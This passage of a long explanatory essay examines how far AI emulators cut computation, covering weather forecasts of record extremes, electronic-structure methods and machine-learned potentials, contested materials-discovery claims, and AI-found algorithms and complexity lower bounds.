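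Neural networks can learn to forecast weather from about 40 years of records, though earlier estimates had suggested that learned forecasts would not work at all. In 1994 Huug van den Dool considered forecasting by finding a past day that looked like today and seeing what happened next. He estimated that finding a close enough match would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Like Levinthal's count of protein shapes, the estimate assumed a crude search. A network can learn how weather patterns change without seeing the same global pattern twice, and it can apply what it learned in one region to another.

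Missing detail may cause other problems. A model whose errors grow unrealistically slowly may give poor probabilities for forecasts several weeks ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are most concerned about networks that emulate the climate over many years, because averaging often removes even more detail from their training data. They also ask whether the missing physics partly explains why AI models struggle with events unlike any in their training data.

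### Storms and records outside the training data

In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained the model, FourCastNet, on data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed, then gave it Category 5 storms to forecast. It could not forecast them accurately, though its general forecasts were as good as before. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some ability to forecast them there, presumably because it had learned from similar storms in other basins.

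Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, including Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast on events that broke local records for heat, cold or wind. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the margins by which records were broken. The underestimate was greater for larger margins. Zhang's team concluded that AI weather models have a structural difficulty extrapolating to unprecedented conditions.

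*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) dispute this. Both point out that the three AI models each gave a single forecast, and that training with squared error teaches a network to predict the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the local record is 39 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38 °C, which is below the record, although the chance of breaking it is 40 per cent. If a researcher later checks only the days that broke the record, the forecast will be 2 °C too low on the 40-degree days and 4 °C too low on the 42-degree days. The shortfall grows with the size of the record, even though no other forecast would have a smaller expected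 squared error. The check leaves out the 34- and 36-degree days, when the forecast was too high.

This is a good explanation of why the AI models fell short, but not of why the physics model's errors were smaller on the same days. A physics forecast picked at random from the five temperatures would predict some records, but it would also average 38 °C on record days and scatter around that value, so its typical error would be larger. Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's high-resolution forecast was warmer than the average of the physics ensemble in more than 80 per cent of record cases, whereas a random pick would be warmer only about half the time. This suggests that the high-resolution forecast ran warmer or was based on better information.

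Some of the gap comes from the data used to judge the forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 with forecasts two days ahead. When they judged the forecasts against ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than the physics model on record heat and cold. When they used the starting states from ECMWF's high-resolution model instead, the physics model did best. For wind records that actually occurred, the physics model had smaller errors with either reference, so there is stronger evidence of a real weakness in the AI models for wind.

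### Ensembles on record heat

A fairer comparison uses ensembles on both sides, because an ensemble can forecast the probability of a record, such as 40 per cent. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on 2022 land temperatures. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble and WeatherGen 21 per cent better.

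Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, so many of its misses came from an error that forecasters know how to fix. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than either AI ensemble.

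These results also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting states from ECMWF's high-resolution model, which contained about 796,000 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contained about 623,000, and only about 317,000 cases were in both. When checked against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, by 7 to 10 per cent. The stations are probably the best guide. The AI ensembles missed about half of the station records completely, and the physics ensemble missed more than 60 per cent.

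Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on the same year and against the same physics ensemble, so the two studies are not fully independent. Their main score measures errors only in the part of the forecast beyond the old record, and it counts both false alarms and missed records.

| Records, judged against ERA5 | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
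| Heat | All four AI ensembles better, by 18 to 34% | All four better, by 2 to 10% |
| Cold | All four better, by 34 to 41% | All four better, by 9 to 17% |
| Wind | Three better, by 16 to 19%; one worse by 29% | Three better; one worse |

The better AI ensembles' advantage over the physics ensemble shrinks at longer range, partly because chaos leaves less for any model to predict. For wind, it also shrinks as speeds rise further above the old record. In ten-day forecasts of speeds far above that record, two of the three better AI ensembles did slightly worse than the physics ensemble.

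For heat, the AI advantage grew as the records became more extreme, reaching 55 to 62 per cent two days ahead. Much of this advantage comes from avoiding false alarms, so it is weaker evidence that the networks can extrapolate than its size suggests. The physics ensemble predicted these extreme heat records about eight times too often. They occurred in only 28 cases, counting each grid cell and time separately, and some of those probably belonged to the same heatwave. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's.

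The two studies are strong evidence against the claim that AI models generally fail when weather breaks a local record. They don't overturn the cyclone experiment, because a local record may be ordinary for a network trained on data from the whole world. London broke its heat record in July 2022, but the network's training data included hotter days in many other places. Sun's team tested storms stronger than any anywhere in the network's training data. Wessel and colleagues say it remains open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, and such events may be too rare for the statistical tests that worked for heat.

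## Electrons, materials and the accuracy of training data

Networks that predict how molecules and materials behave learn mostly from approximate calculations, whereas weather models learn from records that are continually corrected with observations. Like the protein emulators trained on molecular dynamics, these networks can reproduce the errors of the method that produced their training data.

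### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

The Schrödinger equation governs the electrons in a material. Its solution, the wavefunction, gives the likelihood of every possible arrangement of the electrons. Because electrons repel one another, where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are, so a computer can't solve the equation for one electron at a time.

To store a wavefunction, a program could divide space into a grid with K points in each direction, or K³ in total. One electron then needs one number per grid point. N electrons need one number for every combination of positions, or K³ᴺ numbers. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. With only ten grid points in each direction, their wavefunction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

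Like Levinthal's count of protein shapes, this number describes what a crude method would require. Electrons are interchangeable, which reduces it by a factor of up to about 10²⁹, but no computer could store what is left. Practical methods avoid writing out the wavefunction in full.

### Density functional theory

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that a system's lowest energy depends only on its electron density, meaning how much electron charge there is at each point. For the salt example, the density takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. Density functional theory (DFT) uses this result. As Luise, Huang and colleagues explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), the theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one part of the energy. This part, the exchange-correlation functional, covers the quantum effects of electrons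 on one another, and programs have to approximate it. A DFT calculation works roughly like this:

1. The program guesses the electron density.
2. It computes the electric field of the nuclei and the electrons, and adds a correction from the approximate functional.
3. It solves for each electron as if that electron moved independently in this field.
4. It adds up the results to get a new density and returns to step 2, until the density stops changing.

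With the simpler functionals, the computation grows as N³. The simplest, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each point as if it were inside a uniform gas of electrons. More accurate functionals called hybrids usually need N⁴ or more. Even with these approximations, DFT has taken up to 45 per cent of the core-hours on the British supercomputer Archer2, according to *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025).

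### Two years or 19,000 years

A standard test for these methods is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. Its width largely determines which colours of light a solar cell absorbs or an LED emits. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) reports that LDA underestimates band gaps by about 50 per cent on average.

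The GW method starts from a DFT calculation and corrects the energy of each electron level. G describes how an electron moves through the material. W is the repulsion between electrons, weakened because other electrons shift out of the way. In conventional programs, the amount of computation grows as the fourth power of the system's size (N⁴).

Suppose a 128-core machine takes cN³ minutes to run DFT on N electrons and cN⁴ minutes to run GW, with the same constant c, and that DFT takes one minute for 100 electrons.

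| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Using the same constant for both methods is a simplification. If the real constant for GW were ten times smaller, the estimate would fall from 19,000 years to 1,900, which is still far too long to be practical.

The exponent matters more, and a different algorithm can lower it. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the large sums in GW with random sampling, so the work grows almost in proportion to the number of electrons. It computed band gaps for silicon clusters with up to 10,001 atoms and 35,144 electrons, and each energy level took on the order of minutes. By the rule in the table, a GW calculation of that size would take about 2.9 million years.

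The two figures aren't fully comparable. The new program spreads its work over many processors, and it calculates individual levels rather than all of them, though a band gap needs only two. Its quoted precision of 0.03 electronvolts (eV) is the random error from sampling, not the difference from experiment. Still, these caveats explain only a small part of the difference between minutes and millions of years. As with the gravity simulations in the first section, the N⁴ scaling was specific to one method of calculation.

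### How accurate the best calculations are

A completed calculation can still be inaccurate. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev compared band gaps calculated by the GW method with measured ones. Even the fuller of their two versions of the method was off by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

Großmann and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2025. For 94 materials, every method they considered gave a gap they could compare with experiment.

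| Method | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|
| HSE06, a widely used hybrid functional | 0.82 |
| mBJ, a cheaper DFT method for band gaps | 0.58 |
| One-shot GW with simplified screening | 0.46 or 0.57, depending on the starting DFT calculation |
| One-shot GW with full screening | 0.31 |
| Self-consistent GW | 0.60 |
| Self-consistent GW with further corrections | 0.30 |

For comparison, silicon's band gap is about 1.1 eV. The best methods had average percentage errors of around 20 per cent, though small gaps inflate that figure. For lead telluride, the most accurate method gave 0.34 eV against a measured 0.19 eV, so a difference of 0.15 eV became an error of nearly 80 per cent. No method in the comparison comes close to guaranteeing 1 per cent accuracy for an arbitrary material.

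More computation doesn't always improve accuracy. Self-consistent GW repeats the calculation until its results stop changing, but its average error was about twice that of the one-shot version. The one-shot version has two errors that happen to cancel. Repeating the calculation removes only one of them, which makes the calculated gaps about 15 per cent too wide. The most accurate method corrects the remaining error but takes considerably more computation, and the researchers could complete it for only 101 of the 171 materials they tried. They limited those materials to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit, and the whole project still used several million CPU-hours.

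Even the best method is accurate partly by luck. It predicts a band gap of 5.64 eV for diamond, close to the measured 5.5 eV. But it leaves out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error in the opposite direction nearly cancels the omission. Correcting only one of these errors would make the prediction worse.

Some of the measurements are also doubtful. For beryllium selenide, the calculated gap was 3.98 eV and the recorded measurement was 5.5 eV. A later X-ray experiment found 3.8 ± 0.2 eV. The earlier experiment had probably measured a different, wider gap in the same material.

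Researchers are also finding ways to get similar accuracy with less computation. *Band edges and d levels approaching GW accuracy at semilocal cost* (Nagai, Iwase and Shinagawa, 2026) describes a correction applied after an ordinary DFT calculation. The correction uses a simple physical model, rather than a neural network, to estimate the missing part of the interaction between electrons. It typically adds 20 to 40 per cent to the computing time.

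The new method's average error across 454 solids was 0.44 eV. On the 281 that also had results from one-shot GW with simplified screening, its error was 0.42 eV, compared with 0.60 eV for GW. The best GW methods are still 0.1 to 0.2 eV more accurate. The correction also fails when the underlying DFT calculation wrongly gives almost no gap. With one standard functional, the predicted gap was 0.02 eV for a solar-cell material whose real gap is 1.04 eV. A modified functional raised the prediction to 0.78 eV.

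Because the method needs little compute, it can be used to model materials more realistically. Nagai and colleagues simulated the moving atoms of 11 halide perovskites, another family of solar-cell materials, at room temperature and averaged the band gap over many snapshots. The average error was only 0.05 eV, which is partly luck because the method's uncertainty is 0.1 to 0.3 eV. When they used perfectly regular crystals instead, the gaps were 0.5 to 1.1 eV too small. For these materials, using realistic structures would probably improve accuracy more than using a method that needs more compute on an idealised crystal.

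### Machine-learned interatomic potentials

Many users of DFT want to know the forces on atoms rather than the band gap. A machine-learned interatomic potential is an emulator for this purpose. It takes the element and position of every atom and predicts the total energy E. The force on atom i then follows from how the energy changes as the atom moves:

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

where rᵢ is the atom's position. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, describe a family of such networks from Meta. UMA gives each atom a list of numbers and updates it in several rounds, using information from atoms within 6 ångströms. It then combines the lists into an energy. Since each atom has only a limited number of neighbours, the work grows in proportion to the number of atoms, compared with the cube for DFT. Wood and colleagues say that networks of this kind can cut a calculation from hours to less than a second.

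These networks reduce the computation needed for each step of a molecular simulation, but not the number of steps. A recent small version of UMA can compute about 24 steps per second for 1,000 atoms on one GPU. With femtosecond steps, that is about two nanoseconds of motion per day, so a microsecond would take around 16 months. Conventional molecular dynamics is much faster because it computes forces from simple formulas, but those formulas are usually less accurate and often can't describe chemical reactions.

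Most of the computation went into producing training data. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 750,000 years on a single processor core. Meta ran nearly all of them on otherwise idle servers and then made the data public.

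UMA's designers trained it on OMol25 and four other datasets, about 500 million structures in all. They estimated that the main stage of training took around 10²² FLOP. If we assume that each core in the OMol25 project averaged 10 billion operations a second, generating that dataset alone took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 24 times as much.

Even so, the potential can quickly save as much compute as it took to build, because a simulation needs a new prediction at every step. By the lower bound in the first section, an emulator trained on 140 million calculations has to replace more than 140 million others to reach that point. One GPU running UMA on a 100-atom system, at 53 steps per second, makes 140 million predictions in about a month.

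### How errors pass from the data to the network

A potential's error has two parts:

E(network) − E(true) = [E(network) − E(DFT)] + [E(DFT) − E(true)]

A larger network, or more DFT data of the same kind, can reduce only the network's error in reproducing DFT, not the error in DFT itself. Networks can average out random errors in their training data, but if a functional consistently makes a certain bond too weak, the network learns the weak bond. Luise and colleagues point out that force fields trained on DFT data inherit DFT's limitations.

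UMA was trained on five datasets computed with different DFT settings, so the user has to choose which dataset's settings the predictions should follow. The materials data use a functional called PBE, which takes relatively little compute, while the molecule data use ωB97M-V, a hybrid functional that takes much more. The network can therefore predict two different energies for the same atoms, and both can accurately match the data it was trained on.

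For molecules, the error in the training data may now be larger than the error the emulator adds. A recent UMA model differed from DFT by about 1 kcal/mol on average for molecules with compositions absent from its training data. The DFT functional ωB97M-V itself has a weighted average error of 3.2 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, a standard set of chemical energies. The two tests measure different things, so this is only a rough comparison.

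Potentials add problems of their own. The smaller UMA models treat a molecule 7 ångströms from a surface as if the surface weren't there, unless atoms in between connect them. Some potentials also break down during long simulations. *UniFFBench* (2025) found a fourfold range in speed among the potentials it tested, but a 53-fold range in practical efficiency after accounting for failed simulations.

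Reliable potentials can still be accurate enough for many purposes. *ILMlip* (2026) reports a fast potential that predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 kelvin. That is accurate enough to distinguish materials with very different melting points, such as solder and steel, but not to choose between two similar alloys.

One remedy is to train a network on a large amount of DFT data and then retrain it on a smaller set of more accurate calculations. Großmann and colleagues suggest that their GW results can help decide which method is worth using for the smaller set. Another remedy is to improve DFT itself.

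### Learning the missing term

Skala, from Microsoft Research, is a neural network that replaces only the approximate functional in a DFT calculation. Luise and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from wavefunction methods that are accurate to about 1 kcal/mol but take too much computation for large molecules.

The network first learned to predict energies from densities that an older functional had produced, which avoided running a full DFT calculation for every example. In use, though, the functional affects the density, which affects the energy, so a shorter second stage trained the network on densities from DFT calculations that used it as the functional. The energies and densities both improved, so the gains didn't come just from errors in one offsetting errors in the other.

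On GMTKN55, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for ωB97M-V, the most accurate hybrid in the comparison and the functional behind the OMol25 data. Of the eight functionals compared, Skala was the most accurate on 32 of the 55 subsets. On a GPU, Skala's time for the part of the calculation that handles the functional was within 30 per cent of that of a standard fast functional, while hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala.

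This is a real but modest improvement. By the formula in the protein section, an error of 2.8 kcal/mol at room temperature changes the predicted ratio between two states by a factor of about 100. Skala also has surprising failures. Its relative energies for different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms were off by 8.2 kcal/mol on average, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP, a popular older functional.

Skala is weakest where accurate training data are scarcest. It had little training on transition metals such as iron and copper, and on these it only matches established functionals. Strongly correlated materials, in which the electrons' positions depend so heavily on one another that the usual approximations fail, are a harder problem. Luise and colleagues say that producing accurate data for them at scale will take scientific and computational advances.

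A neural network can also represent the wavefunction itself. FermiNet, which David Pfau and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the wavefunction's value for that arrangement. The network's parameters take the place of the impossibly large table. Training needs no examples, because the energy calculated from any trial wavefunction ψ can't be lower than the true minimum E₀:

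⟨ψ|H|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩ ≥ E₀

H stands for the energy terms in the Schrödinger equation. The program samples random arrangements of the electrons, estimates the energy and adjusts the network to lower it. Apart from sampling error, a lower energy is more accurate. The network is not trained to reproduce an approximate functional.

Wavefunction networks therefore improve accuracy, but they are much slower than DFT. The original FermiNet also needs new training for each molecule, whereas later networks cover several molecules at once, which spreads the training over more predictions. The best use of wavefunction networks may be to supply accurate data on small systems. A functional such as Skala could learn from those data, and DFT calculations with that functional could then train a faster potential. Luise and colleagues propose this last step, with conventional wavefunction methods instead of networks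 supplying the initial data.

### From a stable prediction to a real material

The search for new materials is a practical test of these predictions. Riebesell and colleagues estimate that researchers have tested about 10⁵ inorganic combinations in laboratories and simulated about 10⁷, while simple chemical rules allow more than 10¹⁰ four-element combinations. Researchers can search many more candidates with a fast potential than with DFT.

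The usual first test is whether a crystal is stable. Its energy must be no higher than that of any combination of other materials made of the same atoms, not just that of its separate elements. Suppose a compound AB has an energy of −0.5 eV per atom relative to pure A and pure B. If A₃B and AB₃ are both at −0.6, an equal mixture of them contains the same atoms as AB and has a lower energy. AB is then 0.1 eV per atom above the "convex hull", the lowest energy available at each composition, and tends to break down into A₃B and AB₃.

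Matbench Discovery is a leaderboard that tests how well potentials identify stable crystals. About 15 per cent of the crystals in its test set are stable. About 44 per cent of the "stable" labels given by M3GNet, a potential from 2022, are correct, compared with 93 per cent for the top model in late November 2026. That model also finds about 94 per cent of all the stable crystals, and its average energy error is 0.017 eV per atom.

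This is impressive progress at predicting DFT results. The leaderboard uses DFT energies to decide which crystals are stable, so a perfect score would mean perfect agreement with DFT, not with experiment. Wood and colleagues had to retrain UMA to match the benchmark's DFT settings. Riebesell and colleagues warn that small errors matter a great deal near the hull, where many candidates lie. If a crystal is 0.01 eV above the hull, an error of 0.017 eV can easily make it look stable.

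In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME project, the largest search for new materials so far, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. It considered about 380,000 of them the most stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that the method can find real compounds, but 736 is a tiny share of the predictions. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

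In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that it had made no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same sites in the crystal at random. The predictions had assumed that each element had its own sites. The A-Lab team replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but that its aim had been to show what a laboratory could do by itself.

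The disorder that the critics described is a serious problem for the predictions as well as for the robot. If two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,200 kelvin, a typical temperature for making ceramics, that is about 0.07 eV. If a quarter of the atoms are on such sites, the free energy falls by 0.018 eV per atom, slightly more than the average error of the best model on the leaderboard. A standard DFT calculation of an ordered crystal omits this effect, so a potential could match DFT exactly and still predict the wrong form of the material.

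MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates crystals that should have a desired property. The team asked for a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made one of the suggested materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals. Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that it was a disordered compound known since 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data. If so, the prediction of stiffness was fairly good, but the experiment doesn't show that MatterGen can design a new material.

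## What replaces the computation

BioEmu can sample protein shapes in one GPU-hour that would take more than 100,000 GPU-hours to simulate. This speedup doesn't show that a sufficiently intelligent system needs very little compute, because an emulator's speed can come from earlier work, a better method of calculation, or a good choice of what to calculate, and these have different limits. A developer can copy the results of earlier work into a system in minutes. A better method may not exist. Good choices reduce the number of experiments a researcher has to run, but probably not to zero.

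### Work stored in the weights

Training compresses the results of earlier calculations or measurements into a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. BioEmu was trained on 200 milliseconds of simulated motion, and the data for the potentials trained on OMol25 took 6.6 billion core-hours of DFT to produce. Other emulators learn from measurements, such as protein structures, and a count of FLOP leaves out the physical process that folded those proteins.

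Complexity theorists model this as computation with advice, which Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced in 1980. Besides its input, a machine with advice receives a string of extra bits that depends only on the input's length, so all 100-bit inputs share the same advice. Preparing the advice can take any amount of time, because only the machine's running time counts. An emulator under a cap on inference compute is similar, because its weights are the same for every query and the cap does not cover the compute used to produce them.

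Advice can even supply answers that no computation could. One example is the problem of deciding whether the nth program in a list of all possible programs ever stops, where n is written as n ones. The problem is undecidable, but there is only one question of each length, so a single bit of advice for each length is enough.

Advice is also limited by its size. A fixed machine with *a* bits of advice can behave in at most 2ᵃ different ways, while there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign yes or no to every input of n bits. Most of those assignments therefore need about 2ⁿ bits of advice, as much as a complete table of answers. Walrus, the fluid model with 1.3 billion parameters, holds about 21 billion bits if each parameter takes 16, which is enough for a table of yes-or-no answers to every 34-bit input. A protein of 100 residues has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so no network could store an answer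 for each.

A network that does well on unfamiliar proteins must therefore have found regularities in its data and, in effect, learned a better method. Most emulators probably combine stored answers with a learned method, and ordinary accuracy scores make it hard to tell how much each contributes. The tests that removed proteins' binding sites suggest that structure predictors depend heavily on resemblance to stored examples.

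Logical depth measures how much work went into an object. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, defined it in 1988 as the time that a string's shortest program, or one almost as short, takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because no program for them is much shorter than the list itself, and printing a list is fast. A very short program can produce the first million values in Rule 30's central column, but running the rule directly takes about 10¹² updates. If no similarly short program is much faster, the sequence is deep.

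Anyone who already has the list can look up a value almost instantly. Bennett suggested that the value of a message is the work its sender did and its receiver doesn't have to repeat, which is a good description of what a user gets by downloading an emulator. He also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow string into a deep one. If an emulator's weights are deep, a system without them can't recreate them quickly from shallow data, however intelligent it is.

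Bennett's theorem is hard to apply to a particular network, because no program can calculate logical depth in general. The theorem also concerns one exact string. A different, much shallower set of weights might answer the same questions just as well, and finding one would be an improvement in method.

### Better algorithms

In 2026 AI systems found several algorithms that experts had thought unlikely or impossible. The most famous is for 3-SAT, a problem about lists of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

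OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm found by AI, and both checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is at most

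2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which makes the algorithm subexponential. In a polynomial algorithm, it would grow only as fast as log n, so the result leaves P versus NP open.

It also saves nothing in practice. If C is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent still equals n for 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. The real algorithm is worse than this sketch. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that it tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

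The algorithm also gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Many theorems established that other problems were hard if the hypothesis was true. Those theorems are no longer evidence that the problems are hard, though Fortnow points out that they may still be hard.

Finding the algorithm may have taken little compute. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's version with no human input while writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If this one used 10¹² parameters, an assumed figure, it performed about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 3 per cent of the 10²¹ FLOP budget in the first section's example. This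 estimate excludes the compute used to train the model and any used on failed attempts. Failures are common. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's model solved less than 10 per cent of the problems the company gave it for a large release of results in October.

An AI-found attack on HAWK had a much more practical effect. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. Anthropic (July 2026) reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's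 *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving a strength of 128 bits would reduce that work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹. No plausible increase in hardware could speed up an attack that much. HAWK's security, like that of nearly all practical cryptography, depended on the unproved assumption that no attack is much faster than the known ones. Claims that a physical process has no shortcut are usually unproved too, and often fewer experts have looked for one.

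### Hardness that no algorithm removes

A proof can rule out better algorithms, and AI systems also produced some of these proofs in 2026. One concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. If the rows of a two-by-two matrix are (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of n! products, and the only difference is that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign.

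That difference greatly affects how many operations are needed. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. A standard method finds the determinant in about 5,000 operations. For the permanent, a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963 takes about 20 million, and that number roughly doubles each time n goes up by one.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. This settled the VP versus VNP question, which Leslie Valiant raised in the 1970s. VP contains the families of polynomials that such calculations can handle efficiently, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The theorem holds even if each matrix size has its own calculation, using any constants, no matter how long they took to find. It therefore rules out computing the permanent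 efficiently with results stored in advance, as well as with a better algorithm.

The proved minimum is small, however. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. If c is 1, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix needs at least about 3 million operations, only three times its number of entries. Ryser's formula would take more than 10³⁰⁰, so the theorem leaves room for much faster methods.

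The result also applies only to calculations built from addition and multiplication. An ordinary program can examine individual digits and choose its next step based on them, which might make it much more powerful. Fortnow says that the result doesn't settle P versus NP or show that ordinary programs need more than polynomial time for the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. His forecasts deserve some weight, but he has admitted that he failed to foresee how quickly AI would start finding proofs.

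The theorem also requires an exact answer. In 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a polynomial-time method that uses random sampling to approximate, to any desired accuracy, the permanent of any matrix without negative entries. The method doesn't cover the permanents that determine how identical photons spread through a network of mirrors, because those matrices can have negative or complex entries.

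The lower bound for matrix multiplication matters more in practice, because neural networks spend most of their operations on it. The ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. According to Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Google DeepMind reduced the best known exponent to just under 2.3712 in August 2026, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that any method using only the four operations of arithmetic needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, the ordinary method uses 10¹² multiplications and the minimum is 5 × 10⁸, so a better algorithm can reduce the number by at most a factor of 2,000.

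That limits one way of reducing the compute that neural networks need, at least for exact matrix multiplication by arithmetic alone. Methods that come close to the best exponent also tend to be slower than the ordinary method at any practical size. But a developer can avoid the limit by training a smaller network that gives equally good answers with fewer multiplications.

Changing the problem in this way is often easier than solving the original. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, uses this point against Ramez Naam, who had argued that AI would improve slowly because many important problems, such as protein folding and the travelling salesman problem, become exponentially harder with size. The essay argues that hardness results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases. It cites an exact solution to a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711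 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

The essay is right that a problem's worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to what an AI system can achieve, as AlphaFold's success with natural proteins illustrates. But this doesn't show that a convenient approximation always exists. Cryptographers, for instance, try to choose problems that are hard in typical cases and for which a nearly correct answer is useless.

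### Choosing what to compute

A researcher can also save compute by running fewer simulations. Suppose someone wants to find the melting point of a metal among 1,000 possible temperatures, and each simulation shows whether the metal is solid or liquid at one of them. Simulating every temperature takes 1,000 runs, but starting in the middle and discarding half of the remaining range after each run takes only ten. This cuts the total compute by a factor of 100 without a faster simulator or an emulator.

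A run with two possible results can at best halve the number of possibilities, so no planner, however intelligent, can reliably find the melting point among 1,000 equally likely temperatures in fewer than ten runs. Knowing the melting point of a similar metal would narrow the range, but that knowledge comes from earlier work.

In AI research, people often call this skill research taste. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring it, describes taste as the intuition and judgement that guide open-ended research decisions, and calls it a "compute efficiency multiplier". It distinguishes strategic taste (picking a problem) from tactical taste (deciding how to tackle it).

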